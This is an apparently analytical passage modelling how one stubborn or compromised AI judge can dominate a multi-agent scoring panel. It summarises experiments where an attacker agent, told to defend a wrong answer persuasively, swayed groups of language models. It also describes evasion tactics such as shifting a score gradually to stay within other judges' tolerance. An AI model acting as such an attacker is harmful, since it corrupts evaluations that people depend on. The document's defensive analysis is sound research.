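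m = (θ₁y₁(0) + … + θₙyₙ(0)) / (θ₁ + … + θₙ)

The panel mean is therefore an average of the first scores, with each judge weighted in proportion to how firmly it keeps its own. With θ = 0.1, the stubborn judge has a weight of 1 and the four others have 0.1 each, so its share is 1/1.4, or 71%. Its share is half when the other four weights add up to 1, at 0.25 each (ψ = 0.75).

As in the DeGroot model, a compromised judge can yield a little and still have outsized influence, which depends on how firmly it holds to its first score compared with the other judges. If it keeps half its weight on its first score while the other four keep a tenth, its share of the influence is 0.5/0.9, or 56%.

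With one change, the backward trace from the takeover proof gives the same results. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is a DeGroot model with an extra "virtual" member for each judge, fixed at that judge's first score. A trace that starts at an ordinary judge can now stop at that judge's virtual member. With θ = 0.1, each step has a 10% chance of stopping there, an 18% chance of reaching the stubborn judge (a fifth of the remaining 90%), and a 72% chance of moving on to an ordinary judge. The trace eventually reaches the stubborn judge with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.10), or 64.3%. This is the stubborn judge's weight in each ordinary judge's final score, which is therefore 0.643 × 2 + 0.357 × 8, or about 4.1. When θ is zero, the trace can stop only at the stubborn judge, so the probability is 100%.

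These are long-run figures, and most panels stop after a few rounds. The panel mean develops as follows.

| Exchange rounds | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

A 10% weight on the first scores makes a large difference in the long run but little difference over two rounds, and the stubborn judge's share of the outcome still rises above half in round 3. In a small panel with a short exchange, the other judges need to give their first scores substantial weight to get meaningful protection against the stubborn judge.

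Weight on a judge's own current score now matters too. In the DeGroot model such weight only slows the takeover, but *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* shows that it lowers the peer pull once judges also hold on to their first scores. If α is the part of the remaining weight that a judge reserves for its own current score before it averages the panel, then

ψ = (1 − θ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − θ)α)

With θ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, ψ falls from 0.9 to 0.82. The stubborn judge's share falls from 71% to 58%, and the panel ends at 4.5 instead of 3.7. Each of the other judges takes in less from its peers each round but gives its first score the same weight, so that first score has more influence on its final one. If θ is zero, the two factors of 1 − α cancel and ψ is 1 for any α.

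### How the share depends on who reads whom

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* gives formulas for the stubborn member's share in two kinds of network. In a fully connected group, everyone reads everyone else. In a star, one member is the hub, and the others, called leaves, exchange messages only with it. A panel is a star if a lead judge collects the other judges' scores and sends back only its own.

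Let N be the number of judges, ψ the peer pull of every ordinary judge, and w the fraction of attention to peers that goes to the stubborn judge. Slightly rearranged, the shares are

Hub: 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × ψ

Fully connected: 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × wψ / (1 − ψ(1 − w))

Leaf: 1/N + ((1 + (N − 2)ψ)/N) × wψ / (1 − ψ²(1 − w))

The 1/N in all three is the weight of the stubborn judge's own unchanged score in the panel mean. The rest comes from the other judges moving toward that score.

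If the stubborn judge is the hub, each of the N − 1 leaves takes a fraction ψ of its settled score from the hub and the rest from its own first score. The attention weight w doesn't affect this split, because each leaf reads only the hub's score. The other judges' scores can reach a leaf only through the hub, and a stubborn hub doesn't pass them on, so it has this influence even if it is no more persuasive or reputable than they are.

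In a fully connected panel, each ordinary judge weighs the stubborn judge's score alongside those of its other peers. It takes a fraction wψ of its own score directly from the stubborn judge. It also takes some indirectly, through peers who have absorbed part of the stubborn judge's score, and this influence is multiplied by ψ(1 − w) at each further step. The direct and indirect parts add up to wψ(1 + ψ(1 − w) + ψ²(1 − w)² + …), which equals the fraction in the formula.

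A stubborn leaf influences the panel less directly than a stubborn hub, because only the hub reads its score. The leaf's score makes up a fraction wψ / (1 − ψ²(1 − w)) of the hub's settled score. The ψ is squared because indirect influence travels from the hub to an ordinary leaf and back, and the judge at each end dilutes it with its own first score. The factor 1 + (N − 2)ψ covers the hub, which counts as 1, and the N − 2 other leaves, each of which takes a fraction ψ of its score from the hub.

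The table applies the formulas to five judges. The judges in the fully connected panel weigh all five scores equally, as before, and the hub in the last row weighs its four leaves equally.

| Position of the stubborn judge | Share at ψ = 0.9 | Share at ψ = 0.5 | Share passes one half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 92% | 60% | ψ = 0.375 |
| Fully connected | 71% | 33% | ψ = 0.75 |
| Leaf of a star | 62% | 28% | ψ = 0.83 |

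(If the fully connected judges averaged only the other four scores, w would be 1/4 and the shares 75% and 36%.)

A stubborn hub still has more than half of the influence on the outcome when the other judges give equal weight to the hub and to their own first scores. In the paper's experiments with language models, attacks succeeded most often from the hub and least often from a leaf, as the formulas predict.

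For a fully connected panel, the condition for holding more than half of the outcome is

w > ((N − 2)/N) × (1 − ψ)/ψ

In a panel of five with ψ = 0.9, the stubborn judge needs 7% of the other judges' attention, much less than the 20% it gets if they attend to all five judges equally. With ψ = 0.5 it needs 60%, which it might get if it writes long, confident justifications while the others give bare numbers.

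### Why a larger panel helps in one model and not in the other

If all the judges in a fully connected panel weigh each other equally, the stubborn judge's share is

1 / (1 + (N − 1)θ)

| Judges in the panel | θ = 0 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 71% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 50 | 100% | 67% | 17% | 4% |
| 500 | 100% | 17% | 2% | 0.4% |

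If the other judges put no weight on their first scores (θ = 0), the stubborn judge's share of the consensus is 100%, whatever the size of the panel. With any fixed θ above zero, even 1%, that share tends to zero as the panel grows. It falls below half once θ exceeds 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of judges. This threshold is 25% for a panel of five and about 2% for a panel of fifty.

The backward trace shows why such a small change in the assumption can reverse the answer. At each step, the trace stops at an ordinary judge's own first score with probability θ and reaches the stubborn judge with probability (1 − θ)/N. Adding judges lowers the second probability but not the first, so in a large panel the trace nearly always stops at a first score. If θ is exactly zero, the trace can stop only at the stubborn judge, and adding judges just makes it longer.

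A large DeGroot panel moves slowly towards the stubborn judge's score but eventually reaches it. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the scores settle after a time that depends mainly on θ, and a large panel settles before the stubborn judge has had much effect.

The weight the other judges keep on their first scores, θ, matters much more in a long exchange. In a fully connected panel of fifty, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the stubborn judge's share from 10% to 8% after four rounds, but from 47% to 17% after thirty.

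The protection that a larger panel offers depends on members dividing their attention equally. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* also covers the case where the stubborn member keeps a fixed fraction of everyone's attention as the group grows. With w = 0.2 and ψ = 0.9, its share in a very large fully connected group levels off at 64%. A stubborn hub's share barely falls with size, from 92% in a panel of five to 90% as the panel grows without limit, because every added leaf reads only the hub.

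The result also assumes that θ stays the same as the panel grows, which isn't guaranteed. In the rule that Ghaderi and Srikant use, an agent's first opinion counts as much as K peers, so its share of the total weight shrinks as peers are added. If K = 1, an ordinary judge gives equal weight to its own first score and each of the other judges' current scores. In a panel of five where one stubborn judge stays at 2 and the others start at 8, the ordinary judges settle at 5, since (2 + 3×5 + 8)/5 = 5. They also settle at 5 in a panel of fifty, since (2 + 48×5 + 8)/50 = 5. However many judges there are, the settled score is the average of the stubborn judge's score and the ordinary judges' first score.

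An AI judge might well behave like this if its first score is just one of fifty in a list. Adding judges would then be a much weaker defence than the formula with a fixed θ implies, and a designer would have to measure how θ changes with panel size.

Restarting the discussion can remove the protection as well. Suppose the five judges with θ = 0.1 begin each new discussion with their final scores from the last one as their first scores. The ordinary judges end the first discussion at 4.14, the second at 2.77 and the third at 2.27. Each restart replaces their first scores, originally 8, with lower ones, so over many discussions their scores approach the stubborn judge's.

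Wang and colleagues study chains of discussions like this, with a vote after each one that selects the median opinion. Members too far from the median become fully stubborn in the next discussion, while the rest keep a moderate weight on their latest opinion. In their example, one of five members starts at 1 and the others at 0, with equal influence weights and θ = 0.1 for anyone willing to compromise. If all five compromise from the start, the group converges on 1/5. With the voting rule, the outlier is fully stubborn until the others have moved towards it, then compromises, and the group converges on 5/7. This is the same as the mean opinion after one discussion with a fully stubborn outlier. A judge that is stubborn only at first can therefore have a lasting effect, because its later compromise doesn't move the others back towards their first scores.

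### The cost of holding on to first scores

None of these formulas contains a term for which judge is right, so a judge that gives less weight to its peers resists a compromised judge and a correct dissenter equally.

If the work in the five-judge example deserves an 8, the panel's final mean is wrong by 6.0 points with θ = 0, 4.3 with θ = 0.1 and 2.0 with θ = 0.5. If the work deserves a 2 because the four other judges missed a serious flaw, the errors are 0, 1.7 and 4.0. The two errors add up to 6 for every θ, so raising θ reduces the error when the dissenter is wrong by the same amount that it increases the error when the dissenter is right.

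The right balance depends on how often a lone dissenter is right. If either the dissenter or the majority is exactly right, the expected squared error is lowest when the dissenter's share of the consensus equals the probability that the dissenter is right. In a panel of five, if that probability is one in three, the best share is one third, which θ = 0.5 produces. If it is one in five, the best share is one fifth, which is what the plain mean gives without any exchange. With a deliberate attacker on the panel, the probability is lower still, but no value of θ can bring the share below one fifth as long as the panel reports the plain mean.

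Research on the "wisdom of crowds", the accuracy of a group's average estimate, supports a similar conclusion. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, model people who respond to others but partly stick to their initial opinions. They find that social influence helps only if the group's average starts far from the truth. In most cases it makes the average worse, though less so when people stick to their initial opinions. The five-judge panel fits this pattern. Exchange makes its first mean of 6.8 worse if the right score is 8, when the mean is off by 1.2, but improves it if the right score is 2, when the mean is off by 4.8.

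*How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) reports that exchanging estimates improves the group's estimate if the more accurate members have more influence on the outcome, and harms it if they have less. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the judges who hold most firmly to their first scores have the most influence, so exchange helps only if those judges are also the most accurate.

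A group of language models can benefit from listening to a dissenter. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds and fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to their stated beliefs. In one example, most of the agents began with a wrong answer, but the most confident agent had the right one and convinced the majority. It might have failed if the others had kept a large weight on their first answers. Bause and colleagues also found that confidence predicted influence and that the most stubborn agents became the most influential, but they warn that confidence doesn't necessarily reflect competence. A confident judge could lead a panel to a wrong score in the same way.

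*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* raises a further problem. When some judges hold to their first scores more than others, an honest but less competent judge can gain too much influence just by being stubborn. Suppose one of the four ordinary judges has θ = 0.5 and the other three have θ = 0.1. With the fully stubborn judge counting for 1, the weights add up to 1.8. The firmer ordinary judge accounts for 28% of the consensus, and the other three account for 17% between them. Telling judges to stand by their first scores could therefore backfire if some models follow the instruction much more closely than others.

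Holding on to first scores has a benefit even when no judge dissents. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that every language model it tested distorted the opinions that agents passed to each other. Llama 4 Scout, for example, shifted them all downwards. In groups that followed the DeGroot rule, these distortions compounded into a confident but wrong consensus. Groups of the same models that held on to their initial opinions stayed much closer to the correct reference value.

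Suppose every judge starts at 8 and reads the panel's average as 0.1 points lower than it is. In a DeGroot panel, the scores fall by 0.1 points every round until they reach the bottom of the scale. If the judges instead keep a weight θ on their first scores, the scores settle at 7.1 when θ = 0.1 and at 7.9 when θ = 0.5.

How much of this protection a panel has without special instructions depends on the θ of ordinary language models. Bause and colleagues' groups started with different opinions but consistently reached consensus by the last round. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, that normally happens only when members put little or no weight on their first opinions, which also lets a stubborn judge determine most of the outcome.

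## Changes to the averaging rule that stop or limit a takeover

Besides weight on first scores, other departures from the DeGroot rule can hold back a stubborn judge. The rule assumes that judges give weight to every score, however far it is from their own, that they give other judges' scores as much weight in round 20 as in round 1, and that a score can take any value, such as 6.8. A real panel may break any of these assumptions. In the examples below, the ordinary judges put no weight on their first scores, so under the plain rule the judge at 2 would take over the five-judge panel completely.

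### Judges that ignore distant scores

In a bounded confidence model, a judge revises its score using only the scores within a fixed tolerance of its own. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) study a version in which each member moves to the unweighted average of all opinions within its tolerance, including its own.

Suppose the tolerance is 3 points. The stubborn judge's 2 is 6 points away from the four 8s, so the ordinary judges ignore it and average only with each other. They stay at 8, and the panel mean stays at 6.8. If the stubborn judge gives a 6 instead, the others include it in their averages. They move to 7.6, then 7.3, then 7.0, and eventually to 6.

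| Stubborn judge's score | Panel mean before exchange | Ordinary judges settle at | Panel mean after unlimited exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The less extreme judge therefore does more damage, and the most damaging score is 5, at the edge of the tolerance. If the pass mark is 7, a judge who gives a 6 would not fail the work without an exchange, but with one, the panel mean falls to 6.8 by round 3 and the work fails.

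Deffuant and colleagues proposed a similar model in which members meet in pairs. In the form that Noorazar gives, two members whose opinions lie within the tolerance each move part of the way towards the other, usually at most half. In the example, this changes the speed but not the outcome, since a judge at 2 still moves nobody and a judge at 6 still brings everyone to 6 if the meetings continue.

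The protection against the judge at 2 is permanent. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) proves that two groups of opinions can never merge once the gap between them exceeds the tolerance. The judges above the gap average only with each other, so their lowest score can't fall, and for the same reason the highest score below the gap can't rise.

However, the judges must ignore the distant score completely to stop the takeover. If they give scores outside the tolerance a weight of 1/100 instead of zero, the four judges at 8 slowly lower their scores, and after 69 rounds they are within 3 points of the stubborn judge. They then give its score the usual weight of 1/5 and move to 2 at the usual speed. Discounting outliers therefore only delays the takeover, though the delay may be enough for a panel that runs for few rounds.

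The stubborn judge can also influence distant judges indirectly, through judges whose scores lie in between. Suppose the ordinary judges start at 8, 7, 5 and 4. Only the judges at 5 and 4 are close enough to include the stubborn judge's 2 in their averages, but their scores in turn influence the other two. By round 6 all four are below 5, within reach of the 2, and they then fall all the way to it. If they had started at 8, 8, 8 and 5, the judge at 5 would have moved up to 6.2 after one round, out of reach of the 2, and the four would have settled at about 7.0. Whether the tolerance protects a panel with mixed first scores therefore depends on how those scores are spread.

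*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) simulated such chains with fifty ordinary members and a group of "radicals" who never change their opinion. For some tolerances, adding more radicals left them with fewer followers. Hegselmann used a single, evenly spaced set of starting opinions and warns that this may matter, but the five-judge panel can behave the same way. Suppose the ordinary judges again start at 8, 7, 5 and 4, and any of them within reach of the stubborn judge counts its score twenty times. The judges at 5 and 4 drop to 2.7 and 2.4 in one round. They are then out of reach of the other two, who settle at 6.3. With an ordinary weight, the stubborn judge would have drawn all four to its own score.

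A tolerance limits how far the attacker's score can be from the others' at any moment, but an attacker who knows the tolerance can still pull the panel as far as it wants by changing its score gradually. Suppose a compromised judge starts at 5 and then stays exactly 3 points below the others. They include its score in their average every round, so their scores fall by 0.6 points a round. After five rounds they are at 5 and the compromised judge is at 2. If it stays there, the others will keep moving toward 2.

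A tolerance can also prevent agreement when every judge is honest. With a tolerance of 3 points, five judges who start at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 10 form an unbroken chain, because no gap between neighboring scores is larger than 3. But after one round the middle gap is 3.75, and the panel ends with two judges at 3.25 and three at 8.6. According to the tutorial's second part, five is the smallest group in which such a chain can split. In Hegselmann and Krause's example runs with 625 members, a tolerance of a quarter of the scale produced agreement, 15% produced two camps, and 1% left 38 separate opinions. A narrow tolerance keeps out more of the stubborn judges, but it can also divide honest ones, and it shuts out a lone judge that has found a real flaw.

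A judge in a real panel might behave this way if it dismissed a distant score as a mistake or were prompted to disregard outliers, but neither guarantees a fixed cut-off. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, even found that small language models often move outside the range of the opinions they see, which neither plain averaging nor bounded confidence allows. Software that removes distant scores before the judges see them would enforce the cut-off, although an attacker could still lower the panel's scores in small steps.

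### Judges that pay less attention over time

Suppose the ordinary judges always listen to the stubborn judge, but a little less in each round. If w₁ is the weight they give its score in round 1, w₂ the weight in round 2, and so on, the fraction of the original gap that remains after t rounds is

(1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) … (1 − wₜ)

With a constant weight of 1/5, the fraction of the original gap between the ordinary judges and the stubborn judge that remains after t rounds is (0.8)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. If the weight starts at 1/5 and halves every round, the ordinary judges move from 8 to 6.8, 6.3, 6.1 and 6.0, and settle at 5.9. About 65% of the original gap remains, however long the exchange lasts. The panel mean settles at 5.1, and the stubborn judge's share of the outcome is 48%.

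The takeover stays partial if the weights add up to a finite total and none of them equals 1. The product (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) is at least 1 − w₁ − w₂, and the same pattern holds for any number of factors, so the fraction of the gap that remains is at least 1 minus the sum of the weights. In the halving example the weights add up to 0.4, so at least 60% of the gap survives. If the total is finite but larger than 1, the bound applies from the round at which the remaining weights add up to less than 1. The gap can't reach zero before then because no weight equals 1. If the total is infinite, the gap shrinks to zero, because each factor 1 − w is at most e⁻ʷ, and the product of these bounds goes to zero as the sum of the weights grows.

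Hegselmann and Krause use an example with two members, one of whom never listens, to show that the outcome depends on how quickly the other's weight on the stubborn member shrinks. If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the two end in full agreement. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial gap remains. In the five-judge panel, the first sequence would bring the ordinary judges to 2 and the second would leave them at 5.

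Hunter and Zaman find the same condition in their model of noisy posts, where first opinions can keep some influence only if the weights have a finite sum. Weights that fall like 1/t have an infinite sum, so first opinions lose their influence, but the squares of these weights have a finite sum, so the noise dies out too. Judges whose attention fades at this rate settle on the stubborn judge's score, whereas with constant weights they can keep fluctuating around it.

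A long transcript could reduce the attention judges give to each new round. When a panel's prompt contains the whole discussion, as in Chan and colleagues' design, each new round is a smaller part of what a judge reads. Suppose every ordinary judge takes the plain average of all the scores in the transcript so far. The stubborn judge adds another 2 each round, but the other judges add their scores too, and the original 8s stay in the average. The gap between the ordinary judges' scores and the stubborn judge's 2 then shrinks by 1/5 in round 1, 1/10 in round 2, 1/15 in round 3, and so on.

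These weights have an infinite sum, so the ordinary judges' scores eventually converge to the stubborn judge's, but extremely slowly. After four rounds the ordinary judges are at 5.8, compared with 4.5 under the plain rule. The gap between them and the stubborn judge takes 15 rounds to halve and about 47,000 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. With constant weights, it falls to a tenth in 11 rounds. In practice, it hardly matters to a panel whether the sum is finite.

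This protection is mostly accidental. A language model might attend mainly to the latest messages in a long transcript, which would keep the weight roughly constant. Many designs also have no growing transcript. The judges in the lighthouse experiment saw only the previous round's scores. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which runs discussions of up to ten rounds, each prompt from round 2 onwards contains only the agent's own and its neighbours' reasoning from the round before. (It also reminds the agent of its initial belief, which could produce the Friedkin-Johnsen kind of protection instead.)

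Restarting the discussion restores the full weight. With the halving weights, ordinary judges who carry their final scores into a new discussion would end the second one at 4.5 and the third at 3.7. If software computed the revisions itself, it could limit the total weight across all discussions, and the bound above would then hold whatever the stubborn judge did. But this limit would also slow the judges' response to a correct dissenter.

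### Judges that can only give whole numbers

Many rubrics allow only whole-number scores. If each ordinary judge rounds the average to the nearest whole number, the five-judge panel's scores change as follows.

| Exchange rounds | Ordinary judges, exact | Ordinary judges, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 4 |

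When the four ordinary judges score 4 and the stubborn judge scores 2, the panel mean is 3.6. This rounds back to 4, so the ordinary judges stop there and the mean stays the same. In general, an ordinary judge stops changing its score when the weight on the stubborn judge times the gap between their scores is less than half a point. With a weight of 1/5, this happens at a gap of 2 points.

Rounding does little to protect a panel that runs for only a few rounds. After four rounds, the rounded scores are lower than the exact ones. The one benefit comes in round 1, when the ordinary judges give 7 instead of 6.8. If the panel reports the median and the pass mark is 7, the work still passes in that round but fails in the next.

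Rounding protects larger panels much more. If twelve of thirteen judges score 8 and one scores 2, the average is 7.54, which rounds to 8, so the ordinary judges never move. Under the exact rule, they would eventually reach 2.

A finer scale removes most of this protection. If the same five judges score out of 100, with four at 80 and one at 20, the four again stop 2 points above the fifth, but that now leaves them at 22. Whole-number scores protect a panel only when one step on the scale is large compared with the pull of a single judge.

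The direction of rounding also affects how far a takeover goes. *On Distributed Averaging Algorithms and Quantization Effects* (2007) studies networks that average rounded numbers, without a stubborn member. Rounding to the nearest whole number can leave such a network short of agreement, while always rounding down brings it to agreement under fairly general conditions. In the five-judge panel, always rounding down takes the ordinary judges from 8 to 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, which completes the takeover in five rounds. If the stubborn judge is instead at 8 and the other four are at 2, rounding down stops the ordinary judges at 4, whereas rounding to the nearest number lets them climb to 6. A panel that cuts off decimals is therefore more exposed to a harsh stubborn judge than to a lenient one.

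Judges may also keep a more precise opinion than the one they show. *Consensus and disagreement* (2016) models people who see only a discrete version of each other's opinions. It finds that this alone can cause lasting disagreement, but that groups still agree if everyone sees everyone. Adding a stubborn member can prevent agreement even in those groups. If the four ordinary judges remember their own exact scores but see everyone else's rounded to the nearest whole number, they settle at 3.5, so they still don't fall all the way to 2.

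All of these stopping points depend on judges rounding the same way every time. A language model whose score falls between 3 and 4 may answer 3 in some runs and 4 in others. Suppose a judge with an average of 3.6 answers 4 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%, so that its expected answer is 3.6. The expected gap then shrinks by a fifth every round, just as it does without rounding. Since the scores are whole numbers, the ordinary judges all eventually reach 2 and stay there. Abrahamsson and colleagues' result for random yes-or-no votes follows the same pattern.

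A designer could also remove the rounding without noticing its effect. Dhayalkar calculates an unrounded score from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible digit, which avoids the randomness of a single answer. If a panel's judges exchanged unrounded scores for greater precision, the panel would lose whatever protection the rounding had given it.

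## Experiments that place one stubborn agent among language models

The five-judge panel can end anywhere between 2, the stubborn judge's score, and 6.8, the panel's starting mean, depending on how the other judges revise their scores. Only experiments can show where language models fall in that range. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* offers the most direct test, in which one agent in a small group of language models kept defending a wrong answer. The agents answered multiple-choice questions rather than scoring work, so the results apply to judging panels only by analogy.

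### How the experiment worked

The researchers used six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. Each group had four, six or eight agents, including one attacker. The groups answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, where an agent picks the software tool that best fits a user's request. Every question had five options.

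Each agent first answers alone and gives a probability for each option. In each of the ten exchange rounds that follow, an agent receives the question, its own previous answer and probabilities, and the latest answers and reasoning of the agents it is connected to. It then updates its answer and probabilities.

The attacker went through the same steps, but it was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own, to be very persuasive and to resist changing its mind. The ordinary agents' instructions came in four versions, which combined low or medium persuasiveness with medium or high agreeableness. Highly agreeable agents were told to move most of the way towards any peer who gave a reason. Moderately agreeable agents were told to move only if a peer exposed a real gap in their reasoning, and then less than halfway.

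To measure the attacker's success, the researchers first ran each group without an attacker and kept only the questions that every ordinary agent got right by the end. The success rate is the number of ordinary agents' answers to these questions that start out correct but are wrong after round ten, divided by the total number of their answers, including any that were wrong from the start. A change to any wrong option counts, even if it isn't the one the attacker defends.

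In one published example, six Gemini 3 Flash agents, arranged in a star with one hub linked to five leaves, had to choose a tool for sending a text message. The five ordinary agents all started with the right tool. The attacker, a leaf, argued for a pet-food tool, claiming that the obvious choice was a decoy. After one round, the hub had switched and gave the pet-food tool a probability of 0.8. The other four agents switched in round 2, and the group stayed unanimous on the wrong tool until the end.

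Equal averaging can't explain such a fast switch. If the ordinary agents all started with a probability of about 0.1 on the wrong tool, a hub that weighted all six agents equally would have moved to 0.25. To reach 0.8 in one step, it would have had to give the attacker a weight of nearly 0.8.

### One attacker among six agents

Averaged over all models, questions and instructions, the success rate in groups of six was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf. The averages for individual models differed widely.

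| Model | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at a leaf | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| All six | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

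(The rates without an attacker presumably come from repeat runs, because in the runs that selected the questions they would be zero by definition.)

For all six models, the network shapes rank in the order that the share formulas predict, but the size of the effect fits less well with the idea that one agent is enough. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* states that a single stubborn agent is "sufficient to completely hijack the consensus" of agreeable agents it can reach, which is also what the DeGroot model predicts. In a fully connected group of six, if the ordinary agents weighed everyone equally and kept no weight on their first answers, what remained of their original belief would shrink by a sixth each round. By round 4 it would be below half, and every ordinary agent would have switched to the attacker's answer, however confident it was at the start. The predicted success rate after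 ten rounds is therefore 1, compared with an observed average of 0.33.

In fully connected groups, only Gemini 3 Flash had rates close to 1 (0.88 to 0.97), and only when the ordinary agents were instructed to be highly agreeable. With medium agreeableness and persuasiveness, its rate was 0.25 on CommonsenseQA and 0.16 on ToolBench. The March 2026 abstract nevertheless states that one highly stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a group. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, more cautiously refers to conditions under which such agents can dominate.

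### Why a success rate is not a share of the outcome

A success rate of 0.33 doesn't mean the attacker had a third of the influence, because an agent's answer changes only when its belief in a wrong option overtakes its belief in the right one. Its beliefs may shift considerably without changing its answer.

Suppose the ordinary agents start with a probability of 0.9 on the right answer and 0.1 on the attacker's. If a fraction f of their final belief comes from the attacker, they end with 0.9(1 − f) on the right answer and 0.1 + 0.9f on the wrong one. The wrong answer overtakes the right one when f exceeds about 44%, so the attack's success rate would jump from 0 to 100% as the attacker's influence rose from 40% to 50%.

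A panel that averages scores has no such threshold. If a stubborn judge held at 2 and that score carried 40% of the weight in the scores the other judges settled on, their scores would fall from 8 to 5.6. A stubborn agent with a low success rate on multiple-choice questions could therefore still change a panel's mean score substantially.

The choice of questions also makes the ordinary agents look more robust than they might be as judges. The success rate covers only questions that the group answers correctly without the attacker, which are probably the easier ones. An agent that knows the answer to such a question can explain why the attacker is wrong, but a judge that has given an essay 8 and reads a detailed case for 6 may have no comparable reason to keep its score.

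### Agreeable agents, persuasive attackers and larger groups

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a stubborn member always has more influence when the other members are more agreeable. The experiments showed the same effect on average, but two of the language models clearly showed the opposite in fully connected groups. In these groups, the attacker's success rate with GPT-OSS-120B was about 0.05 when the ordinary agents were highly agreeable and 0.14 when they were moderately agreeable. With GPT-5 mini, the rates were 0.03 and 0.16. With Ministral-3-14B, the rates were almost the same, at 0.66 and 0.68.

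With the attacker at the hub, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini did follow the theory. GPT-OSS-120B's rate was 0.95 with high agreeableness and 0.21 with medium, and GPT-5 mini's was 0.83 and 0.47. A likely explanation is that the agents in these two models' groups followed the majority they could see. In a fully connected group, an agreeable agent reads four correct peers and one attacker, so going along with its peers keeps it right. In a star with the attacker at the hub, the attacker is the only peer it reads. (The table that reports these rates labels the trait as stubbornness, but the prompts and the attacker's own settings show that it is agreeableness.)

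The experiment can't show how much of the attacker's success came from stubbornness, because the attacker was also highly persuasive in every condition. In the model, stubbornness keeps the attacker's own answer fixed, and persuasiveness separately raises the weight that the others give it. No group contained an attacker that stuck to its answer without arguing for it, which is how a judge with a dead connection would behave.

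Some evidence suggests that persuasion mattered. The prompt for every exchange round included the instruction "let the most persuasive arguments guide you", which favours whoever argues hardest. When the researchers raised the ordinary agents' persuasiveness from low to medium, the attacker's average success rate in fully connected groups fell from 0.37 to 0.28, presumably because the ordinary agents gave more weight to each other's reasons and less to the attacker's.

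Larger groups generally resisted the attacker better. The researchers tested this with five of the models, using ordinary agents that were moderately persuasive and moderately agreeable. Increasing the group from four agents to eight lowered the attacker's success rate mainly when the group was fully connected or the attacker was at a leaf. An attacker at the hub kept most of its advantage, as the share formulas predict.

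### How well the Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted

The researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the probabilities that the agents reported by minimizing the squared errors. Over all rounds, R², the fraction of the variation that the fit explains, ranged from 0.85 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash.

They also fitted the model to the rounds up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10. R² on these held-out rounds ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. When they updated the parameters after each new round, the fit improved a little for every model, which suggests that the weights drifted during the discussion.

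These figures are high, but the test is easy. The researchers note that such groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. Once the answers have stopped changing, a forecast that repeats round 7 for rounds 8 to 10 also does well. They report no comparison with such a forecast or with a fitted DeGroot model, so the figures don't show how much the weight on first answers improves the predictions.

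It is also unclear what the agents' anchors were, the fixed opinions to which the model keeps pulling each agent back. The researchers describe an agent's anchor in one place as its "initial belief before deliberation" and in another as a mixture of its training and instructions. They don't say whether they set it to the agent's first answer or estimated it from the whole discussion.

The meaning of a good fit depends on whether the model fixes an agent's anchor at its first answer or leaves it free. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.9 on the right answer and settles at 0.3. If the anchor is fixed at 0.9, the model has to explain the drop by the pull of the agent's peers. If the anchor is free, the fit can place it near 0.3, and a close match then doesn't measure how attached the agent is to its first answer. The formulas for the stubborn judge's share, as applied to a panel,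 depend on that attachment.

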